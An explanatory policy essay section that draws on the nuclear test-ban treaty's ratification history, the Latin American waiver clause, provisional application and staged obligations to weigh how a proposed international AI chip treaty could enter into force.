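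The Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* shows that all three chipmaking states signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. Japan ratified it on 8 July 1997, the Netherlands on 23 March 1999 and South Korea on 24 September 1999, so none of them is holding it up.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states on its list have ratified it, and nine are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported that Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the worldwide total to 179, but Tonga is not on the list, so the number of required ratifications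 remains at 35.

The dates in the Dutch database also show that the exponential assumption is too optimistic. Half of the 44 listed states had ratified by the treaty's third anniversary. If all the waits had followed the exponential pattern, the last state would have ratified in about 2015. Thirty had ratified by the end of 2000, and six more had by February 2012, when Indonesia ratified. No listed state has ratified since. The formula describes states that will ratify eventually, but some may never do so.

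The states with the most to give up have mostly stayed out. Only two of the nine states with nuclear weapons, Britain and France, are parties, while all of the other 35 states on the list except Egypt and Iran have ratified. In an AI treaty, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be much closer to the position of the nuclear powers than they were in the 1990s, so their good record on the test ban is weak evidence that they would accept limits on chips.

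One state's failure to ratify has also encouraged another's. When the Russian parliament voted to withdraw its ratification, its chairman complained that the United States had not ratified the treaty in 23 years. During the negotiations, India objected to a rule that the treaty could not take effect without India's ratification, so naming a reluctant state as a required ratifier may harden its refusal.

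The treaty has still had some effect. The head of its organisation, Robert Floyd, counts fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. A monitoring network with 307 certified facilities already sends data on a provisional basis. But inspectors cannot investigate a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force. A lack of inspections would weaken an AI treaty more, because a secret training run produces no seismic waves for monitors to detect.

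Article XIV does little to secure the missing ratifications. Governments that have ratified can meet to discuss ways to speed up ratification, but they need consensus and cannot drop a state from the list of those required. In September 2025 they agreed on more outreach, regional seminars and a list of countries willing to help.

### Starting without every ratification

Negotiators could do better by setting a date after which the states that have ratified may waive the condition. If the treaty could take effect with any two of the three chipmaking states, the 51 percent chance in the first example would rise to 90 percent. The waiver should probably not cover the United States or China, since a treaty missing either one would achieve little. If both must still ratify, each with an 80 percent chance of doing so, the waiver raises the treaty's chance of taking effect from 33 to 57 percent.

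A waiver would also prevent legislators in the remaining state from blocking the treaty for everyone. They would decide only whether their own state joined, and the MIRI draft's ban on sales to outsiders would give them a strong reason to join.

The 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean was supposed to take effect only after every state in the region had ratified it, but each government could waive that condition for itself. Most did, and the treaty took effect among them within a few years. Brazil ratified without waiving the condition and Argentina did not ratify, so the two countries with the region's most advanced nuclear programmes were not bound until 1994. A chip treaty with the same waiver could take effect without the Netherlands, and so without control over EUV machines.

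The waiver would have to be in the original text. A parliament could fairly object if it had approved a treaty on the understanding that all its competitors would be bound and diplomats later removed that condition. A safer clause would let each state decide whether to proceed, although some early ratifiers might then wait too.

Provisional application could start chip reporting and export limits early, but it would offer less certainty because governments can usually end it easily. Funding can also be a problem. Colombia and Guatemala declared that they would owe the test-ban organisation nothing until its treaty took effect, and The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that a lack of money now threatens the organisation's monitoring.

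Legislators have their own reason to be wary of provisional application. Russia applied the Energy Charter Treaty, an investment and trade agreement, provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. If an AI treaty allowed similar claims, a state could face a large bill under terms its parliament had never approved.

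Staged duties would let the easier parts of a treaty begin with fewer ratifications. A registry and export limits could start once the United States, China and one of the three chipmaking states had joined, while production caps waited for all three chipmaking states. Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical path in which the United States and China would test ways of verifying chip use before making a formal agreement. Korean legislators might find inspections easier to accept if they had already seen them work elsewhere.

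But the hard stage might never arrive. Once exporters had CETA's tariff cuts, they had little reason to press for the rest of the agreement. Early export limits could satisfy governments in the same way if they mainly wanted to keep chips from outsiders. Firms could also use the delay to stockpile chips and build more factories.

If a single treaty covered all the stages, parliaments would have to approve the production caps at the start, even if the caps took effect years later. Separate treaties would make the first vote easier, but each later treaty would need its own ratifications, and the odds of ratification would have to be multiplied again.
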